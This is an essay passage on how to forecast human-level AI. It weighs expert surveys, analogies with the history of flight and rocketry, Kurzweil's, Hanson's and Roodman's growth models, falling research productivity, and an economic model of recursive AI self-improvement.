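People who agree about benchmarks can therefore disagree by decades about human-level AI. Epoch AI cites the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters who differ mainly over how informative benchmark scores are. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later. *Forecasting AI Progress* similarly found no significant link between the dates researchers predicted for the milestones and those they predicted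 for human-level AI.

### Should repeated surprises change the forecasts?

A well-calibrated forecaster's predictions should be too high about as often as too low. Someone whose forecasts have been too low for several years, and who expects the next one to be too low as well, should raise it now. Planned Obsolescence similarly warned in 2023 that experts would soon be surprised again because they underestimated future spending. The forecasts for 2026 support that warning, and Steinhardt's second attempt shows that people can correct such a bias. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers were paying for the products.

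Alexander argues against adjusting the experts' dates for bias, because optimists and pessimists each think that only the other side is biased, and many forecasters have already tried to correct for their own biases. 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had moved its AGI estimates earlier in recent years. Anyone who moves those estimates again because of the same benchmark results may be counting the evidence twice.

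Forecasters can also overreact. Metaculus's predicted date for a fairly modest form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find, and fell again in 2022.

The repeated surprises are a strong reason to raise forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI sooner. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the likely year if that happens. The definition required a machine to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. An expert who underestimated progress on every benchmark could still be right about 2050 if automating jobs is much harder than passing tests.

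A question in the 2022 tournament will test this more directly. It asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

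## From Leonardo da Vinci to the Wright brothers to the Moon

Some people argue from the history of flight that human-level AI may arrive sooner than intuition suggests. Leonardo da Vinci was drawing flying machines by about 1490, and the Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, 413 years later. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, after another 66 years. They reason that because the second step took so much less time than the first, the next step, a machine that matches the human mind, might take even less.

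Max Roser makes a more modest version of this argument in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). He starts with the Wrights, points out that many people lived to see both the first aeroplane and the Moon landing, and suggests, without giving a date, that AI could change the world as much within a few decades. A child who was eight at the first flight in 1903 was 74 at the Moon landing in 1969, so it is unwise to dismiss something as impossible within a lifetime just because it sounds strange.

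The full argument also requires that the 413 years measure how long it took to develop flight, that the Moon landing be the next step in the same development, and that human-level AI come next in the series.

### Did it take 400 years to develop flight?

Leonardo studied flight seriously. According to *The Story of Airplane Wings* (2020), he bought birds at markets to sketch them, and one of his journals shows an air screw that looks rather like a helicopter. But he never published this work. After he died in 1519, his notebooks went to a pupil, whose heirs scattered them, and scholars did not start printing most of them until the 1880s. The notebook on the flight of birds came out in 1893, four years after the German engineer Otto Lilienthal published his own book on the subject.

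The designs would have been little help anyway, because most of them relied on a person flapping wings. George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, explained in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) that more than two thirds of a bird's muscular strength is in its chest, but the muscles a man could use to flap wings make up perhaps a tenth of his body.

McLaughlin's *The British in the Air 1809-1903* reports that historians generally agree modern aviation begins with Cayley. In 1799 Cayley proposed an aircraft with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate device to push it forward, whereas earlier inventors had expected flapping to do both. He flew a model glider in 1804 and tested gliders large enough for a person in 1849 and 1853. The work did not continue steadily afterwards. On Verticality's *Sir George Cayley and the Science of Aviation* quotes Wilbur Wright as saying that Cayley had taken the science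 of flying to a point that it "scarcely reached again during the last century".

The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, a history of the Wright brothers, describes the steps that followed. In 1871 the French engineer Alphonse Pénaud flew a small rubber-band-powered model that steadied itself in the air. Lilienthal measured how much lift curved wings produce, and from 1891 he made glides of up to 750 feet in sixteen gliders, until a crash killed him in 1896. Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, collected other people's results in a book and helped design a very stable biplane glider. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew a large, unpiloted steam-powered model in 1896. Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian for reading material on 30 May 1899, and he and his brother Orville flew four and a half years later.

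Development therefore took about a century from Cayley's design. For most of the three centuries before that, nobody was doing useful work on the problem. The history of AI could be stretched in the same way by starting with Ramon Llull, who in about 1300 designed paper wheels for combining ideas mechanically.

### Rockets are not improved aeroplanes

An aeroplane cannot reach the Moon, however good it is, because its wings hold it up by pushing air downwards and its engine needs oxygen from the air. A rocket carries its own oxygen and pushes against its own exhaust, so it works in empty space.

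Rockets have a separate history. Chinese soldiers were using gunpowder rockets in the thirteenth century, well before Leonardo was born. In 1903, a few months before the Wrights flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the mathematics of reaching space by rocket. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. The New York Times, which had mocked him in 1920 for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Wernher von Braun led the team that built Germany's V-2 missile, which reached space in 1944, and later the team that built the Moon rocket.

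The aircraft industry did contribute lightweight structures, instruments and test pilots, but the 66 years from 1903 to 1969 are not the time it took to turn an aeroplane into a spacecraft. Tsiolkovsky's paper also happens to date from 1903, so counting from it to the landing gives the same 66 years, while counting from gunpowder rockets gives about 700.

### The leap that was due in 1980

The two intervals can also be treated as the start of a shrinking series. The first, at 413 years, was 6.3 times as long as the second, at 66 years. If the third is shorter by the same factor, it lasts 10.5 years, and the next comparable leap comes in about 1980. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applies a similar method to the whole of human history in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* and arrives at about 2040.

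Many people in 1969 did expect another leap by then. Within two weeks of Apollo 11's return, von Braun proposed sending twelve people to Mars in two ships that would leave in November 1981 and arrive in 1982. President Nixon did not fund the plan and instead approved the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981 and never went beyond low Earth orbit. Von Braun had allowed 13 years, and 57 have now passed without anyone going to Mars, so the wait is already about 4.4 times as long as he expected.

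Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, so anyone who extrapolated from Apollo to further human space travel was badly wrong. *Space AI* (2025) lists milestones in space and AI side by side, and pairs Artemis I, which flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, with GPT-4 in 2023. NASA planned the next mission, Artemis II, for 2026, to take four astronauts around the Moon without landing. Apollo 8's crew had already orbited it ten times in 1968. Robotic missions have progressed much more, landing on a comet in 2014 and flying a small helicopter on Mars in 2021.

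Money explains much of this. NASA received more than 4% of US federal spending in 1966 and about 1% by 1975. The quick journey to the Moon depended on a race with the Soviet Union, and once the United States had won, few voters wanted to pay for the next step.

The date of 1980 also depends entirely on which events go into the calculation. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, published by EAA, an association of aircraft enthusiasts, points out that by 1903 people had been flying for 120 years, starting with the Montgolfier brothers' first balloon to carry passengers in 1783. The table repeats the calculation for several reasonable choices of events.

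| Events compared | First interval | Second interval | Next leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo (1490), Wrights (1903), Moon (1969) | 413 years | 66 years | 1980 |
| Cayley's design (1799), Wrights, Moon | 104 years | 66 years | 2011 |
| Leonardo, passenger balloon (1783), Moon | 293 years | 186 years | 2087 |
| Lilienthal's glides (1891), Wrights, Moon | 12 years | 66 years | 2332 |

Progress slows down in the last row, even though Lilienthal's glides contributed far more to the Wrights' flight than Leonardo's drawings did.

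### Which year was AI's first flight?

Even if flight had developed exactly as the argument assumes, the analogy would give no date for human-level AI until someone decided which events in AI correspond to which events in flight. If the Dartmouth Conference of 1956 corresponds to the Wright brothers' first flight, adding the 66 years from that flight to the Moon landing gives 2022. ChatGPT was released that year, but hardly anyone claimed then that a machine had reached human level.

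| Assumption | AI's "first flight" | AI's "Moon landing" |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 corresponds to the Wrights | 1956 | 2022 |
| 1956 corresponds to the first balloons and AlexNet (2012) to the Wrights, with AI moving faster | 2012 | 2043 |
| AlexNet corresponds to the Wrights, at the historical pace | 2012 | 2078 |
| 1956 corresponds to Leonardo | 2369 | 2435 |

In the second row, AI took 56 years to make the equivalent of aviation's progress from balloons to powered flight, which took 120 years. At that faster pace, AI would take 31 years to make the equivalent of aviation's progress from powered flight to the Moon, which took 66.

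Serious people have held views similar to the last row, though it may look absurd in 2026. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Shieber (1994) thought that AI in the early 1990s was about where flight had been in Leonardo's time, so a prize for passing the Turing test was as premature as a prize for flying would have been then. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Robin Hanson expected computers to take two to four centuries to become as capable as brains, or about a century if scientists learn to copy a brain into a computer.

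A forecaster could not choose between the rows without already knowing how close AI is to human level, which is what the comparison was supposed to show.

### What people forecast about flight

Forecasts about flight made just before 1903 are more useful than the intervals between Leonardo, the Wright brothers and the Moon landing, because they show how well people could judge an invention that was nearly finished. The best-known forecasts predicted that flight would take much longer than it did.

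Wilbur Wright made one of them. In the summer of 1901, he and Orville tested a new glider at Kitty Hawk. It produced much less lift than they had calculated and turned the wrong way when Wilbur tried to steer. On the way home he predicted that people would not fly in the brothers' lifetimes, according to the National Park Service. In a 1908 speech he recalled telling Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". He added, in the wording given by the quotation website Quotewise, that he had since "distrusted myself and avoided all predictions". Others give the figure as a thousand years. All three versions are recollections of a gloomy conversation, so none is reliable as an exact forecast. If he did say fifty years, his forecast was about 25 times the actual wait of two years.

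His pessimism came largely from a wrong number. Engineers calculated a wing's lift as

lift = *k* × wing area × (air speed)² × a factor for the wing's shape and angle

where *k* was a constant that the engineer John Smeaton had published in the eighteenth century. People had used his value of 0.005 for nearly 150 years. The Wrights concluded that it should be 0.0033, which reduces the lift by a third. To make up for this, a glider has to meet the air √(0.005 ÷ 0.0033), or 1.23, times as fast. The brothers had expected their 1900 glider to carry a pilot in a wind of 21 miles an hour, and 1.23 times that is 26. In practice it had needed over 25, although it also had to tilt far more steeply than planned, so the constant was not the only problem.

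In late 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and in about three weeks they tested 38 small wings made partly from hacksaw blades. They used the results to design a much better wing for their 1902 glider, and they fixed the steering problem by adding a rudder. Wilbur knew as much about flying as anyone alive, but he had mistaken the effects of a faulty table for a problem that would take decades to solve, and he could not tell the difference until he had done the experiments.

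### Newcomb and the cube law

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers, argued more formally in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that flight depended first of all on new scientific discoveries. In the same article, he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

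According to a newspaper summary, his next article, *The Prospects for Flying*, mainly argued that if an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load.

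This is correct, and it was a fair objection to Langley, who believed he could carry a person by enlarging his 1896 model. But other inventors did not have to keep the same design. The Wrights' 1900 glider weighed 52 pounds and had 165 square feet of wing. Their 1901 glider had 290 square feet and weighed 98 pounds, rather than the 121 pounds expected from Newcomb's rule. A larger machine can also fly faster, and doubling the speed quadruples the lift.

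Newcomb wrote that nobody could build a practical machine for flying long distances out of the materials, mechanisms and sources of power then known, though he is often quoted as saying that flight was impossible. In October 1903 he also thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover forces that let them fly between continents faster than a bird. Today in Science History prints both passages. His forecast was of the "not by these methods" kind, like Dreyfus's about computers, and it failed because the Wrights flew using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. In 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his words in its account of an aeroplane journey of more than a thousand miles.

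Newcomb's reputation also made it harder for people to notice that he was wrong. *They Wouldn't Believe* names his article as one reason most Americans dismissed the first reports of the Wrights' flights.

### "One million to ten million years"

On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-sized machine fell straight into the Potomac River with its pilot, who was unhurt. Two days later, and 69 days before the Wrights flew, The New York Times published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years, on the assumption that a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight and one with no wings needed ten thousand.

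The figure was at least partly a joke mocking Langley. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* accepts that the editorial was fair about his machine, which crashed again on 8 December. The editorial's reasoning was still bad, because evolution has no goal and changes a species slowly over many generations, while the Wrights could test a wing and then a better one on the same day.

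Here are these forecasts beside some others about air and space travel.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 1809: families and goods travel by air | "soon" | first powered flight after 94 years, first airline after 105 |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: people fly | fifty years or more | 2 years |
| Newcomb, 1901–1903: practical flight | until new discoveries | flown without them in 1903 |
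| The New York Times, 1903: a machine that really flies | 1–10 million years | 69 days |
| President Kennedy, 1961: Moon landing | by the end of 1969 | July 1969 |
| Von Braun, 1969: people reach Mars | 13 years | not after 57 years |

Cayley's forecast was as rash as any by AI's founders. If by "soon" he meant twenty years, the first flight alone took 4.7 times as long as he expected. Kennedy's Moon target, like Japan's Fifth Generation project, was a plan with a budget, but Kennedy's engineers already knew the physics and had rockets that could reach orbit.

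### What the slow forecasts prove

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Wilbur Wright and The New York Times as a warning about AI. Its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* tells readers to be suspicious of claims about what cannot happen soon, and says it is unclear how much more warning people will get. The history supports this suspicion. An expert's doubt is a poor guarantee that an invention is far off, because even its inventor can think it is fifty years away when it is two years away.

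But expert doubt is not evidence that an invention is close, either. If nine out of ten experts are doubtful when an invention is two years away, and nine out of ten are doubtful when it is two hundred years away, then an expert's doubt does not help distinguish the two cases.

People also remember Newcomb's doubts because the Wrights flew. Few people quote those who correctly doubted Kahn and Wiener's forecast that Americans would hibernate or mine with nuclear explosives by 2000. Comparing AI with flight alone selects one of the great successes, and *some examples of technology timelines* tries to correct for this by comparing AI with several inventions. AI might turn out like flying cars, which are possible but have never become practical, or like speech recognition, which improved gradually for a long time.

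### Brooks: human-level intelligence is on the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue that human-level AI is very far away. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), he writes that when surveyed, he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person. In his version of the analogy, AI researchers from 1956 onwards built hot-air balloons, kites on ropes and gliders. Deep learning then gave them an engine light and powerful enough for real flight. He expects AI to transform war, trade and ordinary life, as aeroplanes did.

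Brooks, however, compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He says that a hundred years of improvements to the present kind of AI won't achieve it, because researchers need to invent the equivalent of rockets. He calls this a more detailed version of the old story about building longer ladders to reach the Moon. Dreyfus told the same story about climbing a tree.

He adds that nobody knows how hard the journey will be. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth and equally dense, he writes, today's rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows why:

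loaded mass ÷ empty mass = *e*^(speed needed ÷ exhaust speed)

Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, and a typical rocket's exhaust speed is 3.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to weigh about 15 times as much full as empty. On the planet twice as wide, the speed needed doubles, which squares the ratio to about 215. At four times the Earth's width, the ratio is more than 46,000. Someone in 1800 could not have done this calculation, and Brooks thinks people today are equally ignorant about intelligence.

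This is a good argument for being uncertain, but it doesn't support Brooks's conclusion that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody knows how hard the problem is, it may be easier than expected as well as harder. Spaceflight, for instance, would be easier on a planet half as wide as the Earth, where a loaded rocket would only have to weigh about four times as much as an empty one.

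His own example is also consistent with a fairly short wait. Someone who said in 1903 that no aeroplane would ever reach the Moon would have been right, but people landed there 66 years later because others were already working on rockets. AI researchers may likewise be working on the successor to deep learning now, or may need only a modest addition to it.

Brooks says he began with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them, so the analogy illustrates his view but gives it little independent support. Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because the air runs out, and Brooks doesn't identify a comparable limit for deep learning. A reader commenting below his essay objects that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the way to human-level AI contains many partly intelligent machines that are useful in themselves and teach researchers something about minds.

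Brooks's defenders could reply that these useful machines may still be the wrong kind. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, describes a cartoon in which a researcher who ignores birds sets a numerical target for flight and ends up building a catapult. Researchers could make a catapult throw a stone further each year without learning how to fly. High benchmark scores might mislead people about intelligence in the same way. But a catapult can't learn new tasks, while a single language model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematics problems.

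### Kokotajlo: engines and bird muscle

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to found the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build a useful machine, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where a simple one would work. People often say that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood, but birds were too. In 1900 nobody fully understood how birds soared or kept their balance, and aeroplanes still use far more energy than birds do.

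Kokotajlo suggests that the date of the first flight depended mainly on engines. A flying machine needs a lot of power for its weight, and he guessed that engines had matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle shortly before 1903. A research assistant then collected data on historical engines, and the graph showed people flying at about the time engines reached that ratio. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights flew first because they were clever, but that engines determined the decade. For AI, he proposes that the corresponding quantities are the size of a neural network and how long it trains, and that human-level AI might follow within a few years of networks matching the human brain in size and a human lifetime in training time.

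This resembles the old method of using computing power to predict when AI will arrive, but adds a historical case in which the method seems to have worked. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence because it is a single case, and asks for a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature. His data were also incomplete. The figure for birds came from one species, and many of the figures for steam engines included the weight of the whole locomotive.

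The history of flight also includes cases that are awkward for him. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped 185 feet in France at a height of eight inches. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, built a four-ton biplane with two 180-horsepower steam engines. It rose a few inches above its rails and crashed. Both machines had enough power to leave the ground but no proper means of control. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that engines were already good enough and that balance and steering were the remaining problem. *The Wright Brothers* quotes him as saying that once someone solved it, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

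Kokotajlo can partly answer this. The problem of control delayed flight for about a decade after Maxim, which is a short delay if the aim is to predict the right decade. He also argues that extra power makes the design problem easier, because an inventor with a very powerful engine can use a crude design. But he later admitted that the crude aircraft he proposed as an example would not have been stable. He had assumed that a low centre of gravity would keep it upright, a mistake that some early experimenters had also made. He wrote that the embarrassment made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

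A harder problem is that Cayley used the same method in 1809 and got the date badly wrong. He wrote that flight required only an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He calculated that a new kind of steam engine could do the work of six men and weigh about 160 pounds with its fuel and water, little more than one man, so he thought the condition was almost met. But he was comparing the engine with a whole man, not with the flight muscles of a bird. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, which gave it roughly ten times the power per pound that Cayley had estimated for the steam engine. He had identified the right quantity 94 years before the Wrights flew, but he set the threshold much too low.

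*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues that AI researchers should learn more from neuroscience, raises a different objection. Many AI researchers aim at human-level intelligence, whereas aircraft engineers do not aim at "bird-level" flight. No aeroplane can land on a twig, find its own food and raise young. If human-level AI has to do everything a person can, the fair comparison is with an artificial bird, which nobody has built. Kokotajlo is mainly interested in whether AI will transform the world, and aeroplanes did that without copying birds. His analogy therefore fits definitions of human-level AI based on useful work much better than definitions based on matching people in every respect.

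It is also unclear whether AI has passed his threshold, because he deliberately left the brain's "size" and "training time" vague. If the measure is total computation, and Moravec's estimate of the brain is right, Google's PaLM passed a human lifetime's worth in 2022, and human-level AI should be due about now. If the measure is the size of the network, AI still has much further to go. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the largest network was a thousandth the size of the brain. Assuming he meant GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a brain-sized network would need 175 trillion. The largest openly available models in 2025 had about one trillion, less than a hundredth of that.

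## Does technical progress in general speed up?

The intervals from Leonardo to the Wrights to the Moon could help to date human-level AI only if technology as a whole sped up in some regular way. Ray Kurzweil says that it does. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil, in *Accelerating Intelligence*, says that this rate doubles every decade. The two claims agree if the first decade of the century runs at twice the starting rate, the next at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times:

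10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to design new ones, and the computers filled in many of the details. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

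The feedback is real, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration. If each new computer halves the time engineers need for a given design, a new design twice as complicated as the last will take just as long, and one three times as complicated will take longer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of AI research that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Kurzweil also has no unit for progress in general, so nobody can check whether its rate has doubled.

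### Why recent milestones crowd together

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supports the law with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the age of each milestone against the wait until the next one, both in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the waits shrink towards zero as the milestones approach the present. The flight argument makes the same kind of comparison with only three events.

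But people list recent events in finer detail than old ones. The chart shows the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones, but shows agriculture, which took thousands of years and many inventions, as one.

Suppose that inventors have made exactly one invention a year for 10,000 years, all equally important, and that people remember a smaller share of the older ones.

| Years ago | Inventions made | Share remembered | Inventions listed | Typical gap |
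|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 years |
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 1% | 9 | 100 years |
| 10–100 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 years |
| 1–10 | 9 | 100% | 9 | 1 year |

The gaps shrink a thousandfold even though inventors never sped up, and the gaps form the same straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone in 1500 with the same kind of memory would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). Jürgen Schmidhuber admits that the pattern in his own series of historical events may come from how people remember the past.

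Kurzweil also plotted 15 lists of milestones that other people had compiled, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This guards against his bias in choosing events, but everyone who compiled the lists was looking back from roughly the same time. The chart would look much the same whether or not progress had sped up.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output is a better measure because economists can try to estimate it in the same way for every period. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years, as a series of modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

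| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated the date of the change by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as brain growth, it will end in 2072. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and a simpler version of the model gives dates from 1963 to 2162. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that the next transition was either overdue or due by about 2075.

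Hanson's other 1998 estimates also varied. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* suggested a wait of about 150 years, while *Long-Run Growth Trends* said the change might come within 50 years.

Hanson tested his model by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would become the dominant mode in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates, a serious weakness in a model used to predict a date. The test was also fairly easy, since the data up to 1900 already included the industrial revolution.

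Events since 2000 provide another check. Hanson combined an old mode and a new one with the formula

total output = (old*ᵃ* + new*ᵃ*)^(1/*a*)

where a low value of *a* makes the change gradual. When the two modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their rates. Industry's rate is about 11% a year and farming's is under 0.1%, so the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020 and doubling every 12 or 13 years. In fact, its latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

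Hanson's data do not cover AI. He argues separately that only something that could replace human labour would matter enough to cause another jump, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. This is a reason to expect fast growth after human-level AI, but it cannot be used to predict when that AI will arrive.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced Hanson's separate modes with one continuous curve. At its core is the equation

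growth rate = *s* × output*ᴮ*

where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, which means that each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by 46%. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take 13 years, then nine, then six. An endless series of such doublings adds up to only 41 years, so output becomes infinite on a particular date.

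In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied an equation of this kind to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked later in the 1960s, and in late 2026 there are about 8.3 billion people.

Roodman added random shocks and fitted his model to world output since 10,000 BC. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The date was 2031 when he used only the data up to 2000. Including the next 19 years delayed the predicted date by 16 years because growth since 1960 has been slower than the curve requires. The same method gives 2175 for population alone. For world output per person, it implies that an explosion should probably have happened before 6600 BC.

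The old data are also very uncertain. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and filled many later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In the online discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity*, he conceded that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may be no more useful than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it could collapse or grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, though he doesn't believe that output will become infinite. This is a reasonable argument for considering a wider range of futures, but poor support for 2047 or any other particular year.

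### Would the models survive a different history?

In *Non-causal models*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a test for models that extend a pattern without explaining it. The test is to look for plausible changes to history that would alter either the model's data or the event it predicts, but not both. If such changes are easy to find, the model probably leaves out something important.

Hanson's model fails because the timing of earlier economic changes and the difficulty of copying a brain could each have been different without affecting the other. People might have started farming much earlier if more animals had been suited to domestication, and an ancient Greek city might have begun the industrial revolution. Either would have changed Hanson's dates without making a brain any easier to copy into a computer. If human brains had been easier to preserve and slice, scientists might have copied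 one by the 1970s, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier economic record. Armstrong thinks Kurzweil's law fails for similar reasons, but he could not find a small change that would clearly have stopped Moore's law.

Readers raised some good objections. One pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, so its timing may have depended less on luck than Armstrong supposes. Another said that Moore's law looks more reliable only because it is based on about 25 doublings, while Hanson's model is based on only four growth modes. That is true, but having more data is a good reason to trust Moore's law more.

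Roodman's model does better on the first half of the test. Its growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so a plague that delayed the wheel by a thousand years would also delay later growth. But the model fails the second half, because intelligence could be much easier or harder to build without changing 12,000 years of economic data. The flight intervals fail the first half, because the Moon landing might have come decades later, with no obvious effect on AI, if President Kennedy had chosen a different contest with the Soviet Union.

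### More researchers, fewer results each

The recent evidence mostly points away from a general acceleration. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law. To keep up that pace, companies had to increase their research effort about 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 contributed only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in the early 1970s. If companies had stopped adding researchers, progress would probably have slowed.

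Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth from new ideas is the product of the two, so it is now a little over half as fast as it was in the 1930s (23/41 ≈ 0.56).

Robert Gordon found a similar slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Gordon thinks growth slowed because electricity, running water and cars changed almost every part of life, whereas computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. Official figures probably miss much of the value of free online services, but they also missed much of the value of earlier inventions such as antibiotics.

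*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity normally rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. For example, if productivity starts at 100 and rises by two points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed roughly constant between those dates. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that professional forecasts of productivity fit this pattern better than they fit exponential growth.

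Roodman argues that falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration over the very long run. For most of history, more output fed more people, who then had more ideas. That link has weakened, and American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Machines that could do research would restore the link, because extra income could pay for more of them. One can therefore accept all of Bloom's figures and still expect a boom after human-level AI. But the boom would come after the machines, so we cannot use past growth to predict when they will arrive.

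### Has AI begun to speed itself up?

There is direct evidence that progress within AI has sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before. The best score has kept roughly that pace since, rising about 16 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026. The trend has therefore sped up once, whereas Kurzweil's law requires it to speed up continually.

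Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI's contribution to AI research could keep accelerating progress by itself. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would continue to speed up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

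The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as a given level of ability takes less computing to reach. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5 on Epoch's scale, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, more productive.

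Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers little or no help at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The engineers were probably exaggerating, and if the true gain was only twofold, it was about 4% a point.

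But AI's help has been increasing, and if the whole fourfold gain came from the last ten points, each of those points added 15%, right at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold.

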